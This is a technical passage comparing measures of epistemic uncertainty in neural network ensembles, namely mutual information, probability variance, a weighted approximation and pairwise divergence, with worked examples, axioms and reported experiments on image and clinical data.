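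If the five members start with equal credence, the entropy of the credences is ln 5, or 1.609. If the label on B is "yes", Bayes' rule multiplies each credence by the probability that the member gave to "yes" and rescales the results. The credences become 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, and their entropy is 1.429, so the label reduces the uncertainty about the members by 0.180. A "no" reverses the order of the credences and gives the same reduction, so the expected reduction is 0.180, which equals the mutual information.

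On C, a "yes" label would raise the credence in member 5 from 0.20 to 0.50 and reduce the entropy by 0.276, whereas a "no" would hardly change the credences and would reduce the entropy by only 0.0005. The ensemble gives "yes" a probability of 0.04, so the expected reduction is 0.04 × 0.276 + 0.96 × 0.0005, or 0.0116. The unlikely "yes" label therefore accounts for nearly all of the mutual information on C.

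The equality holds in general. After label k, the credence in member m is p_mk/(M p̄_k). The resulting information about the members is

(1/p̄_k) · (1/M) Σ_m p_mk ln(p_mk / p̄_k)

Multiplying by the probability of the label, p̄_k, and adding over the labels gives the average divergence again.

This interpretation comes from active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people should label next. *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (MacKay, 1992) derived an information-based criterion for choosing a classifier's training data. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) introduced the current form in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. They wanted to find the input whose label would most reduce the entropy of the posterior over a model's parameters. Doing this directly takes a lot of computation, because one has to update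 the posterior for every possible label of every candidate input. With 1,000 candidate photographs and ten classes, that means 10,000 updates. The entropy of a posterior over many parameters is also hard to calculate.

Houlsby and colleagues avoided both problems by using the symmetry of mutual information. Learning the label reduces the entropy of the parameters by the same amount, on average, as learning the parameters reduces the entropy of the label. Computing the second reduction requires only the entropies of the predictions under the current posterior. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because it picks inputs for which the average prediction is uncertain but the predictions from individual settings of the parameters are confident.

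Ranked by predictive entropy alone, A, B and D would be equally worth labelling. According to Houlsby and colleagues, classification programs that use this measure can keep selecting points near the boundary between classes or in noisy regions, where more labels help little. Subtracting the expected entropy removes the noise that the members agree about.

Depeweg and colleagues tested the difference on three small problems in which networks predicted numbers. Over 150 rounds, the program chose new training points by either mutual information or predictive entropy. The networks were scored by their log-likelihood on test data. Log-likelihood is the log loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better. Mutual information did better when the amount of noise varied between inputs (−1.79 against −1.92) and on a simulated system with complicated random movements (1.18 against 0.57). The two criteria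 were about equal on a problem where the outcomes formed two clusters (−2.04 against −2.06), because total and epistemic uncertainty were high in the same places.

Information about the members is not always useful. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* warns that criteria based on this information assume the set of hypotheses is correct, and suggests that this may be their main weakness. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) adds that BALD ignores which inputs users want predictions for. For example, the members may disagree strongly about a bizarre photograph, but learning its label may not improve the predictions for ordinary ones.

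### From entropy to the standard deviation

To connect the mutual information with the spread, let f(p) = p ln p. The mutual information is then

I = Σ_k [(1/M) Σ_m f(p_mk) − f(p̄_k)]

For each class, approximate f near the mean by a parabola:

f(p) ≈ f(p̄_k) + f′(p̄_k)(p − p̄_k) + ½ f″(p̄_k)(p − p̄_k)²

Now average over the members. The first term cancels against f(p̄_k), and the second vanishes because the distances from the mean add up to zero. The average of the squared distances is the class variance, s_k². Since the second derivative of p ln p is 1/p, the result is

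I ≈ ½ Σ_k s_k² / p̄_k

In a yes/no task, both classes have the same variance, s², and 1/p̄ + 1/(1 − p̄) equals 1/(p̄(1 − p̄)). The formula becomes

I ≈ s² / (2p̄(1 − p̄))

The factor p̄(1 − p̄) in the denominator is the total variance of the outcome, by the law of total variance. The mutual information is therefore about half the epistemic share of the total variance. This share is 32% on B, 2.6% on C and 2.0% on D, so the mutual information is approximately 0.160, 0.0130 and 0.0100, respectively.

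Among yes/no inputs with the same mean, the denominator in the formula is constant, so the spread and the mutual information give nearly the same ranking. For example, A, D and B all have a mean of 0.5 and come in that order under both measures.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) derives the formula for any number of classes and uses its terms to show which classes the members disagree about. On C, the term is 0.0125 for "yes" and 0.0005 for "no". The two classes have equal variances, but the formula attributes 96% of the disagreement to "yes", the rare class. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) obtains an expression of the same form for large training sets and credits the two-class version to MacKay.

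A similar relation holds when the members predict numbers. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, assumes that each member predicts a normal distribution and that all have the same variance, V. If the members' means have variance W, the mutual information is at most

½ ln(1 + W/V)

For the five temperature forecasts of 18 to 22 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, V is 9 and W is 2, so the bound is 0.100 nats. Kirsch warns that variance and mutual information can diverge when the predictions have several peaks or very unequal amounts of noise.

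### Smith and Gal's unweighted version

Smith and Gal had found a different link between the two measures in 2018, while studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network confidently wrong. Other researchers had detected such inputs fairly well from the variance across Monte Carlo dropout passes, though this measure had no clear justification. Smith and Gal argued that the variance worked because it approximates the mutual information.

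They replaced the logarithm in p ln p with the first term of its series around 1, ln p ≈ p − 1. This turns p ln p into p² − p. Averaging over the members and subtracting the value at the mean leaves

I ≈ Σ_k s_k²

Dividing by the number of classes gives the mean variance that the earlier detectors used.

Replacing ln p with p − 1 is accurate only for probabilities near 1. At p = 0.5, ln p is −0.69 and p − 1 is −0.5, but at p = 0.04, ln p is −3.22 and p − 1 is only −0.96. The effect on the result depends on the second derivative, which is always 2 for p² − p. For p ln p it is 1/p, which is 2 at p = 0.5 and 25 at p = 0.04. The unweighted formula therefore treats every class as if its mean probability were 0.5.

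| Input | Exact mutual information | Weighted, ½ Σ s_k²/p̄_k | Unweighted, Σ s_k² |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.180 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| C | 0.0116 | 0.0130 | 0.0020 |
| D | 0.0101 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

The two formulas agree on B and D, whose means are 0.5. On C, the unweighted formula gives about a sixth of the exact value.

The unweighted sum of the class variances is still useful as a lower bound on the mutual information. In a yes/no task, the curvature of the negative entropy is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is never below 4, so the mutual information is at least ½ · 4 · s² = 2s², which is the sum of the two class variances. Pinsker's inequality, a standard lower bound on divergence, extends this result to any number of classes. A large sum of variances therefore guarantees a large mutual information, but the mutual information can also be large when the sum is small.

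### Why C and D change places

D's spread is 0.071, over twice C's 0.032, but its mutual information is slightly lower, at 0.0101 against 0.0116. The variance on D is five times that on C, but the formula divides the variance by p̄(1 − p̄), which is 6.5 times as large on D (0.25 against 0.0384) and so more than offsets the difference in variance.

The reversal also appeared with the standard deviation of the logits, but there the gap was much wider, 0.79 on C against 0.29 on D. If v is the variance of the logits and the members are close together, three measures of disagreement differ only by powers of p̄(1 − p̄):

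| Measure | Approximate value | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the logits | v | 0.63 | 0.082 |
| Mutual information | ½ p̄(1 − p̄) v | 0.0121 | 0.0102 |
| Variance of the probabilities | (p̄(1 − p̄))² v | 0.0009 | 0.0051 |

Mutual information thus gives more weight to disagreement near 0 and 1 than the standard deviation of the probabilities does, but less than the standard deviation of the logits. If a member's prediction moves from 0.9999 to 0.999999, its logit rises by 4.6, but the mutual information hardly changes.

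The base-rate correction that divides every member's odds on D by nine shows the same thing. It leaves the variance of the logits unchanged but lowers the variance of the probabilities by 86%. The mutual information drops by about 63%, because a "yes" is now less likely, which reduces the expected information from a label.

### When the approximation fails

The parabola approximates p ln p well only if every member's probability differs from the mean by a small fraction of the mean. A gap of 0.06 is small when the mean is 0.5 but large when it is 0.04. *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity* (2025) derives the same kind of expansion for comparing two ways of sorting data into groups. It notes that the accuracy depends on these relative gaps, not on the size of the mutual information, and that errors arise where the expected share is small.

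Monte Carlo dropout can easily produce such a case. Suppose 49 of 50 passes give "yes" a probability of 0.001 and one pass gives it 0.5. The mean is 0.011 and the exact mutual information is 0.039, but the weighted formula gives 0.225, which is nearly six times as large. The one high value dominates the variance, and the formula divides that variance by a very small mean.

The weighted formula can be many times too high, but it is never less than half the exact mutual information. Since ln x is at most x − 1, each member's divergence from the mean is at most Σ_k (p_mk − p̄_k)²/p̄_k. Averaging this bound over the members shows that the mutual information is at most Σ_k s_k²/p̄_k, which is twice the value of the weighted formula.

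Toure and Stephens propose a check that uses the next term of the expansion, which depends on how lopsided the members' probabilities are. For class k, let m_3k be the average of (p_mk − p̄_k)³. The size of the third-order term relative to the second-order one is

ρ_k = |m_3k| / (3 p̄_k s_k²)

They treat the approximation as unreliable when ρ_k is above 0.3, and describe this threshold as a practical tolerance that depends on the task. In the dropout example, ρ for "yes" is about 14.5, so the approximation fails this check. On C, ρ is 0.30, at the threshold, and the approximation is 12% too high.

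The check misses errors that don't come from lopsidedness. The members' predictions on B are symmetric around 0.5, so ρ is zero, but the approximation is still 11% too low. The error comes from the fourth-order term, which depends on how far the extreme predictions are from the mean.

Adding the third-order term does not reliably make the estimate more accurate. On C it would lower the estimate from 0.0130 to 0.0093, which is further from the exact value of 0.0116. The full series for p ln p converges only if no member's probability is more than twice the mean, and member 5's is 2.5 times the mean. Toure and Stephens use the term only as a warning, partly because including it can make the estimate negative.

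They tested the approximation on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. They ran 30 passes on each of 7,948 test images, drawing new weights from an approximate posterior each time. The Pearson correlation between the approximate and exact values, which measures how closely they follow a straight line, was 0.988. The Spearman correlation, which compares only their rankings, was 0.998. The approximation passed the check for over 94% of images from the two mildest grades, but for 82% and 63% of images from the two more severe grades. The most severe grade had a mean probability of only about 0.06.

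Correlations this high show that the formula preserves the ranking, but its values can still be off by a constant factor. Toure and Stephens also report the ratio of the approximate to the exact value on other image collections. When they trained the whole network in a Bayesian way, the ratio was 1.00 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 1.02 on CIFAR-10, which both have ten classes, and 1.17 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, most with tiny probabilities. With Monte Carlo dropout, the ratio on CIFAR-100 was 1.89. Reusing a pretrained network and training only a new last layer also inflated the approximation.

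The exact mutual information is just as easy to calculate from the members' probabilities, and it also splits over the classes. The term for class k is the average of p_mk ln(p_mk/p̄_k), which is the probability of the label times the information the label would give. Toure and Stephens acknowledge this but prefer the approximate terms because the exact ones shrink toward zero for rare classes. For a class with a mean probability of 0.01, the exact term is at most 0.046, while the approximate one can reach 0.495. The larger approximate value may help in a score meant to draw attention to rare and dangerous classes, but it is wrong as an estimate of mutual information.

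### One form under every proper scoring rule

The variance and the mutual information both measure how much expected loss a forecaster would save by learning the true probabilities before making the forecast, but under different losses. Hofman and colleagues define this saving for any proper scoring rule. It equals the average divergence of the mean prediction from each member's prediction, where the divergence is the extra expected loss from stating one forecast when another is true.

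With the squared error, a forecast of q has an expected loss of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

if the true probability is p. The first term remains even for the best forecast, so the extra loss is (q − p)². Setting q to the mean and averaging over the members gives s². With the log loss, the extra loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its average is the mutual information.

| Quantity | Squared error | Value on B | Log loss | Value on B |
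|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of the mean | p̄(1 − p̄) | 0.25 | Predictive entropy | 0.693 |
| Expected loss after learning which member is right | Average p_m(1 − p_m) | 0.17 | Expected entropy | 0.513 |
| Saving | s² | 0.08 | Mutual information | 0.180 |

With several classes, adding the squared errors over the classes turns the saving into Σ s_k².

Neither ranking of C and D is wrong. Learning which member is right would reduce the squared error by 0.005 on D and only 0.001 on C, but it would reduce the log loss slightly more on C than on D. The log loss penalizes misjudging a rare outcome more heavily than the squared error does, and its curvature increases toward 0 and 1, while the curvature of the squared error is constant.

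The measure depends on the choice of loss. If the loss counts only wrong classifications, the saving is 0.24 on B, 0.06 on D and zero on C, because every member favours "no" on C. A user who worries more about missed cases than false alarms would need a different loss, under which the disagreement on C could matter.

Hofman and colleagues base their own measure on a forecaster who reports the probabilities of a randomly chosen member. Under squared error, this exactly doubles the epistemic part, from 0.08 to 0.16 on B, so published formulas for the "Brier" version of epistemic uncertainty can differ by a factor of two.

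### The bias of small ensembles

The mutual information computed from a small ensemble is too low on average. With M members, its expected value is about (M − 1)/M times the value for an infinitely large ensemble. The same factor applies to the variance computed with divisor M.

The bias comes entirely from the predictive entropy. The average of the members' entropies is unbiased, but their mean prediction varies around that of an infinite ensemble. Since entropy is concave, this variation lowers the expected predictive entropy. The mean of M independent members has 1/M of the variance of a single member, so by the expansion above the shortfall is about I/M, where I is the mutual information of the infinite ensemble. The expected estimate is therefore about (1 − 1/M)I, or 80% of I with five members.

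Kirsch gives an exact relation that explains the direction of the bias. If we divide 100 networks into 20 groups of five, the mutual information of all 100 equals the average mutual information within the groups plus the mutual information between the groups' mean forecasts. The mutual information within a single group leaves out the disagreement between groups, so on average it is lower than that of all 100.

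The factor can be accurate even when the members disagree strongly. If half of all possible networks give "yes" a probability of 0.1 and the other half give it 0.9, an infinite ensemble has a mutual information of 0.368. Ensembles of five networks average 0.299, or 81% of that.

It fails when disagreement is rare but severe. Suppose 98% of networks give 0.001 and 2% give 0.5, the same proportions as in the dropout example. An infinite ensemble then has a mutual information of 0.039. About nine times in ten, an ensemble of five includes no network that gives 0.5, so its mutual information is zero. Averaged over many ensembles of five, the mutual information is only 45% of the infinite-ensemble value, whereas the variance is still exactly 80% of its own. Wimmer and colleagues expect small ensembles to miss unusual predictions systematically for this reason, and point out that this affects the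 epistemic estimate in particular.

Multiplying the mutual information by M/(M − 1) corrects the typical bias, though not in cases like the last one. Like the choice of divisor in the variance, this correction matters when setting thresholds or comparing ensembles of different sizes, but it does not change the ranking of inputs.

Toure and Stephens divide by one less than the number of passes when they compute the variances, but by the full number when they compute the exact mutual information. This mismatch introduces a separate error. It raises the approximation by only 3% with their 30 passes, but would raise it by 25% with five members. The estimate for C would then be 0.0163, about 40% above the ensemble's exact mutual information.

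## Which measure of disagreement to use

The standard deviation of the probabilities ranks D above C, while mutual information does the reverse. Measures can be compared by listing the properties a good one should have. Variance and mutual information differ on only one such requirement for epistemic measures, and whether that requirement is desirable depends on the decision. The two perform about equally well in most experiments with ensembles. The choice between them matters most when the important class is rare.

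### The axioms

Wimmer and colleagues propose six axioms for measures of uncertainty. No measure should be negative. An epistemic measure should be zero when all members agree, and highest when every possible forecast is equally plausible. It should not fall when the members move further apart around the same mean, and it should not change when they all shift by the same amount in the same direction. The aleatoric measure should rise when all members move equally towards an even forecast.

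The table applies the five epistemic axioms to three measures. The weighted score is ½ Σ s_k²/p̄_k, which approximates the mutual information. Toure and Stephens use this score as a measure in its own right.

| Requirement | Variance | Mutual information | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zero when all members agree | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highest when every forecast is equally plausible | No | No | No |
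| Does not fall with more spread at the same mean | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unchanged when all members move equally | Yes | No | No |

All three fail the third requirement. If the members' probabilities of "yes" are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance is 0.083 and the mutual information is 0.193. If half the members give 0 and half give 1, both measures are higher, at 0.25 and 0.693. Wimmer and colleagues consider this wrong, because the second set of predictions rules out every probability except 0 and 1 and so reflects more knowledge than an even spread. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

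Schweighofer and colleagues defend the higher value. They imagine a machine with a button that always lights the same lamp, either red or green, but nobody has pressed it yet. A single press would remove all the uncertainty, so they think the epistemic part should be at its maximum beforehand. They think the size of the differences between possible forecasts matters for prediction, not the number of forecasts. That seems right for deciding whether to collect another label, which is what the mutual information was designed for.

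The expected entropy can also violate the axiom about the aleatoric part. Suppose four members predict 0.325 and one predicts 0.95. Adding 0.05 to each prediction moves the mean from 0.45 to 0.50 but lowers the expected entropy from 0.544 to 0.529. The average of p_m(1 − p_m) always rises when adding the same amount to every prediction moves the mean closer to 0.50.

### More spread at the same mean

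Inputs D and B illustrate the fourth requirement. The mean prediction is 0.5 on both, but each member's prediction is four times as far from the mean on B as on D. The variance rises from 0.005 on D to 0.08 on B, and the mutual information rises from 0.0101 to 0.180.

Researchers disagree about whether the mutual information always grows when the members spread out around a fixed mean. Wimmer and colleagues state that it does not, and Toure and Stephens repeat this in their table of axioms. Sale and colleagues prove that it does. Their result is easy to check. Fixing the mean also fixes the predictive entropy, and because entropy is concave, spreading the members out can only lower the expected entropy. The mutual information is the difference between the two, so it must grow.

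Wimmer and colleagues compare two equally likely forecasts, 0.45 and 0.95, with an even spread of forecasts from 0 to 1. This example does not test the axiom, because the mean changes from 0.70 to 0.50. The mutual information rises anyway, from 0.168 to 0.193.

### Moving all members equally

The fifth requirement does separate the measures. Subtracting 0.35 from every member's probability on D gives the second row below.

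| Members | Mean | Variance | Mutual information | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.0209 | 0.0196 |

The variance stays the same and the other two roughly double. Sale and colleagues see this as an advantage of variance, because they think epistemic uncertainty should depend on how spread out the plausible forecasts are, not on where they lie.

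But the axiom assumes that equal steps in probability are equal changes of opinion. On D, the highest odds are 2.25 times the lowest before the move and 6.3 times the lowest after it, so the members now disagree more about the strength of the evidence. If "equally" meant equal steps in log-odds, the standard deviation of the logits would pass the test, but the variance of the probabilities would not.

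### The dispute over rare classes

Variance meets the fifth requirement, but its upper limit, p̄(1 − p̄), shrinks to zero as the mean approaches 0 or 1. If one member in a hundred gives a class a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0, the variance is only 0.0099. Toure and Stephens call this boundary suppression. They also cite 2021 work by Camarasa and colleagues on segmenting images of the carotid artery, in which class-wise variance tracked errors less well than an entropy measure did.

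Dividing by the mean removes the suppression, because the weighted score for a very rare class can still approach ½. Toure and Stephens accept that this breaks the fifth axiom, but argue that it is worth doing because rare classes often matter most in safety-critical work.

There is also a reasonable case for variance. If every member assigns an event a probability between 0 and 0.02, a forecast within that range cannot be far wrong in absolute terms, and a low score correctly reflects this. Dividing by a small mean also makes the score depend heavily on one or two unusual members, which a small ensemble may or may not include by chance.

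### Matching the measure to the decision

Suppose someone acts when the forecast probability of "yes" exceeds c, with losses scaled to c for a needless action and 1 − c for a missed case. If the true probability is p, the average loss is c(1 − p) from acting and (1 − c)p from not acting, so the wrong choice adds an average loss of |p − c|. A forecast of q leads to the wrong choice only if c lies between p and q.

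Adding up this extra loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight, gives ½(q − p)², half the extra squared error. Weighting each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Variance therefore suits someone whose threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Mutual information gives thresholds near 0.05 about five times as much weight as thresholds near 0.5, so it suits cases where people might act on a small probability.

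Someone who knows the threshold needs neither measure, because they can calculate how much learning which member is right would reduce the expected loss. In the earlier disease example, the treatment threshold is 0.048, a needless treatment has a loss of 1, and a missed case has a loss of 20. The mean on C is 0.04, so the patient goes untreated. If member 5 is right that the probability is 0.10, the expected loss is 2.0 without treatment and 0.9 with it. The other four members support the decision, so learning which member is right would reduce the expected loss by 1.1/5, or 0.22, on C and would not reduce it on D.

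### Comparing members with each other

Schweighofer and colleagues direct their objection to using the mean in place of the true model's prediction at the mutual information, because it averages each member's divergence from the mean. They propose comparing the members with each other instead, using the expected pairwise Kullback–Leibler divergence:

EPKL = (1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j Σ_k p_ik ln(p_ik / p_jk)

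On B, the divergence between members 1 and 5 is 1.758, and the average over all 25 ordered pairs is 0.419. Gillis and colleagues leave out the five pairs that match a member with itself and divide by M(M − 1), which gives 0.524. The mutual information on B is 0.180. When members are close together, the average over all M² pairs is about twice the mutual information, so the two give much the same ranking. That average is 0.0237 on C and 0.0202 on D.

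Suppose a random draw decides which member is right. The pairwise measure is the expected extra log loss from using the forecast of a member chosen by a separate random draw, and the mutual information is the expected extra log loss from using the mean forecast. The mutual information is therefore the relevant measure for a system that forecasts the mean, and using it doesn't require believing that the mean is the truth. The objection is stronger when a system uses only one of the networks to make its predictions.

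The pairwise measure also has no upper limit. Suppose four members give an outcome a probability of 0.90 and the fifth gives it 0.0001. Lowering the fifth to 0.000001 raises the pairwise measure from 1.64 to 2.31, but the mutual information stays at 0.333. If one member gives zero probability to an outcome to which another gives a nonzero probability, the pairwise measure is infinite. Schweighofer and colleagues consider this correct, but in practice it lets one overconfident network determine the score.

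Gillis and colleagues criticise the amount of computation, which grows with the square of the number of members, M. Five members need 20 comparisons, and 100 members need 9,900. However, simplifying the double sum makes the computation grow only in proportion to M. Averaging p_ik ln p_jk over all pairs gives p̄_k times the average of ln p_jk, so the expression equals the covariance between p_k and ln p_k across members, summed over the classes. In a yes/no task, this is the covariance between the members' probabilities and their logits.

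Schweighofer and colleagues tested both measures on networks trained on ImageNet. They used each measure to pick out images of unfamiliar objects, and then ordinary photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random image of the kind sought scores higher than a random ordinary test image. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Source of the members | Unfamiliar objects: mutual information | Unfamiliar objects: pairwise | Difficult photographs: mutual information | Difficult photographs: pairwise |
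|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.682 | 0.720 | 0.829 | 0.860 |
| Ensemble of last layers only | 0.561 | 0.605 | 0.694 | 0.813 |
| Ensemble of whole pretrained networks | 0.717 | 0.718 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

The pairwise measure clearly helped when the members shared most of their weights. When each member was a whole network, it made no difference on one task and did slightly worse on the other.

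### Gated margins and intervals

Gillis and colleagues propose a score that takes less computation for deciding whether to trust a prediction. It compares the gap between the two most probable classes with the spread of the members' predictions. A larger gap relative to the spread indicates a safer decision.

The same paper uses a gate to reduce the probabilities of classes on which the members disagree. For each class the gate is 1 − e^(−p̄/(ks)), where training can adjust k. With k = 1 and the spread calculated using the divisor M − 1, the gate for "yes" is 0.998 on D, 0.79 on B and 0.68 on C. It is lowest on C because the gate depends on the ratio of the mean p̄ to the spread s, and the spread on C is almost as large as the mean. The method multiplies each member's probabilities by these gates and rescales them to sum to one.

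Credal sets avoid averaging. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that someone considers possible, with no weights for how plausible each one is. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) builds one from the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class. On B the interval for "yes" runs from 0.10 to 0.90, on C from 0.01 to 0.10, and on D from 0.40 to 0.60.

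Intervals are easy to use with a known threshold. For example, the treatment threshold of 0.048 lies inside the interval on C and outside the one on D. But an interval depends only on the most extreme members, so adding members can widen it but never narrow it. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method that discards outlying predictions to keep the set from growing too large.

Wang and colleagues also train the members differently, because they think disagreement between random seeds mainly reflects the randomness of training. With five members and the default setting, the members learn from the hardest 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100% of the examples in each batch. The members then represent different assumptions about how far future data will differ from the training data. Wang and colleagues report better detection of unfamiliar inputs than with standard deep ensembles and earlier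 credal methods.

### A test on diabetic eye disease

Toure and Stephens also used their network for grading diabetic eye disease to compare ten scores when some errors are much more serious than others. The 39,970 retinal photographs came from three public collections. There are four grades, and the two highest require treatment. The system defers the images with the highest scores to a doctor and grades the rest itself. A critical miss is an image from one of the two highest grades that the system does not defer and assigns to a lower grade.

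The table shows the rate of critical misses among the higher-grade images that the system keeps. The first column of figures gives the area under the curve of this rate against the share of images kept, and the second gives the rate when the system keeps 80% of all images.

| Score for deferral | Area | Miss rate at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.604 | 0.401 |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.339 |
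| Variance, summed over all classes | 0.457 | 0.341 |
| Variance, summed over the critical classes | 0.650 | 0.409 |
| Binary mutual information, critical classes | 0.452 | 0.367 |
| Weighted score, summed over the critical classes | 0.327 | 0.321 |
| Weighted score, larger of the two critical classes | 0.285 | 0.302 |

Although they differ on the fifth axiom, mutual information and the summed variance performed almost equally, with overlapping bootstrap intervals. When the score covered only the critical classes, however, the weighting reduced the area from 0.650 to 0.327. The most severe grade had a mean probability of about 0.06, so its variance was small even on images where the members disagreed about it.

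Two things change between 0.285 and 0.436. The best score uses the weighting and also takes into account which classes are dangerous, while the mutual information treats all classes alike.

The way the study counts misses also favours the weighted score, because an image that the system assigns to a higher grade can never be a critical miss. At equal variance, a critical class with a mean of 0.06 scores 15 times as much as one with a mean of 0.90, so the weighted score tends to keep images that already look serious and defer those that look harmless but leave some doubt. The binary mutual information also focuses on the critical classes, but it gives similar weight to disagreement near 0 and near 1, and its area was only 0.452. A clinic may want to defer apparently harmless cases, but the area includes no penalty for needless referrals.

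The ranking of the scores changed with how the members were produced. With Monte Carlo dropout, the best weighted score had an area of 0.419, close to mutual information at 0.425. A third kind of score did far better, at 0.197. It combines the weighted scores of a lower and a higher grade, and counts them only if members that give one grade a higher probability tend to give the other a lower one. With a deep ensemble of five, this third score had an area of 0.223, compared with 0.390 for the best weighted score and 0.447 for the critical-class variance.

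### Unfamiliar inputs and deferred predictions

Targeting particular classes can make detection worse when nobody knows which classes a change in the data will affect. Toure and Stephens trained a Bayesian network to predict deaths among intensive-care patients, then gave it records of newborns, a group absent from its training data. Detecting the newborns with the weighted score over both outcomes gave an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.802 for mutual information and 0.778 for summed variance. Using only the score's term for death lowered the AUROC to 0.740.

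In a second task, the network, trained to classify pictures of clothing, had to recognise Japanese characters as unfamiliar. The weighted score reached 0.735, mutual information 0.724 and variance 0.710. With a deep ensemble on the hospital data, the three measures performed almost equally, at 0.753, 0.752 and 0.750.

Sale and colleagues tested ensembles of five convolutional networks on the same clothing and characters. Mutual information scored 0.969 and variance 0.959. The choice of networks therefore changed the score by more than 0.2 between the two studies, while the choice of measure changed it by at most 0.025 within either study. On another pair of data sets, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, Sale and colleagues found 0.760 for mutual information and 0.761 for variance.

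Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) make the broadest comparison, in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*. They classify the information measures by which model makes the prediction and which stands in for the true model. Each can be a single network, the ensemble mean or all the members in turn, which gives nine combinations. They repeat the objection to using the mean in place of the true model, but acknowledge that this often works well and that only this choice guarantees finite values.

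They trained ensembles of ten networks on each of four image collections. For selective prediction, they measured accuracy on the test images the system kept, averaged as the share kept varied from half to all. When the ensemble mean made the predictions, accuracy was 90.23% with predictive entropy, 90.07% with mutual information and 89.78% with pairwise divergence, against a baseline of 83.02%. When one fixed network made the predictions, the best measures were those that compared that network with all the members, but they beat mutual information by only about 0.1 percentage points.

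On unfamiliar data, measures of total or aleatoric uncertainty usually did better than epistemic measures, perhaps because the images contained little noise. Many researchers expect the opposite, but an epistemic measure came first in only one of 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image collections. Epistemic measures were more useful for detecting moderate corruption of familiar images, such as blur.

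The results for choosing training examples were also mixed. On handwritten digits, mutual information did as well as predictive entropy, and pairwise divergence was among the worst. On pictures of clothing, predictive entropy and even expected entropy beat every epistemic measure. Pairwise divergence may do poorly here because members that are nearly certain influence it strongly.

### Whether the two kinds can be separated

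Using an epistemic measure assumes that uncertainty can be split into an epistemic and an aleatoric part. Wimmer and colleagues doubt that these parts should add up to the total, because total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before training. If they share a scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even if the outcome is highly random.

Sale and colleagues justify the sum by defining both parts as expected losses. The aleatoric part is the loss that would remain after learning which hypothesis is right, and the epistemic part is the loss that this knowledge would remove, so the two add up to the total by definition. But the remaining loss is averaged over the hypotheses that are plausible now, so the aleatoric part still depends on how much the members have learned.

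An experiment by Wimmer and colleagues shows how strong this dependence can be. They trained ensembles of ten networks on increasing fractions of CIFAR-10. The entropies in the table range from 0 to 1.

| Share of training data | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.710 | 0.232 |
| 2% | 0.443 | 0.332 |
| 10% | 0.155 | 0.152 |
| 100% | 0.048 | 0.071 |

The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty fell by 93% as the training set grew, although the noise in the test photographs does not depend on the size of the training set. With very little data, each network's predictions had high entropy, so the expected entropy was high and was mistaken for noise in the photographs. The mutual information was also lower with 1% of the data than with 2%, although less training data should mean more epistemic uncertainty.

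In a large 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, the two estimates had rank correlations of at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 on ImageNet for all the methods that represent uncertainty as a distribution over predictions, according to Toure and Stephens. Mucsányi and colleagues took this as evidence that the methods fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Some correlation is unavoidable, however, because neither estimate can exceed the predictive entropy, and both must therefore be small on any image where that entropy is small.

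De Jong and colleagues replied in 2026 with a proof that valid estimates must correlate when the noisy cases are also hard to learn. They propose testing instead whether each estimate changes with its own kind of uncertainty and stays the same when only the other kind changes. Deep ensembles with the entropy decomposition came closest to passing, but no method passed completely.

Pretraining made the ensemble much worse at separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.312 between the epistemic estimate and the true aleatoric uncertainty when the networks were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The correlation was 0.985 when the networks were first pretrained on ImageNet, so the epistemic estimate mostly followed the noise.

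Toure and Stephens found the same pattern by replacing 10% to 50% of the training labels with random ones. They divided the percentage rise in the epistemic estimate by the percentage rise in the aleatoric one, so a ratio of zero means label noise left the epistemic estimate unchanged. The ranges below cover the five noise levels.

| Training | Mutual information | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing pictures, whole network | 0.005–0.023 | 0.002–0.005 |
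| CIFAR-10, whole network | 0.009–0.040 | 0.004–0.047 |
| CIFAR-10, new last layer on a frozen pretrained network | 0.737–1.830 | 0.760–1.970 |

The weighted score had the lower ratio in nine of the ten tests that trained the whole network, but the difference between the measures was tiny compared with the effect of freezing the pretrained layers.

The ideal ratio may not be zero, because noisy data also provide less information. If someone who knows nothing about a coin tosses it 100 times, the epistemic variance afterwards is 0.0024 if half the tosses were heads, but 0.0003 if 98 were. Wimmer and colleagues also expect epistemic uncertainty to rise somewhat as data get noisier.

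## What disagreement between members captures and misses

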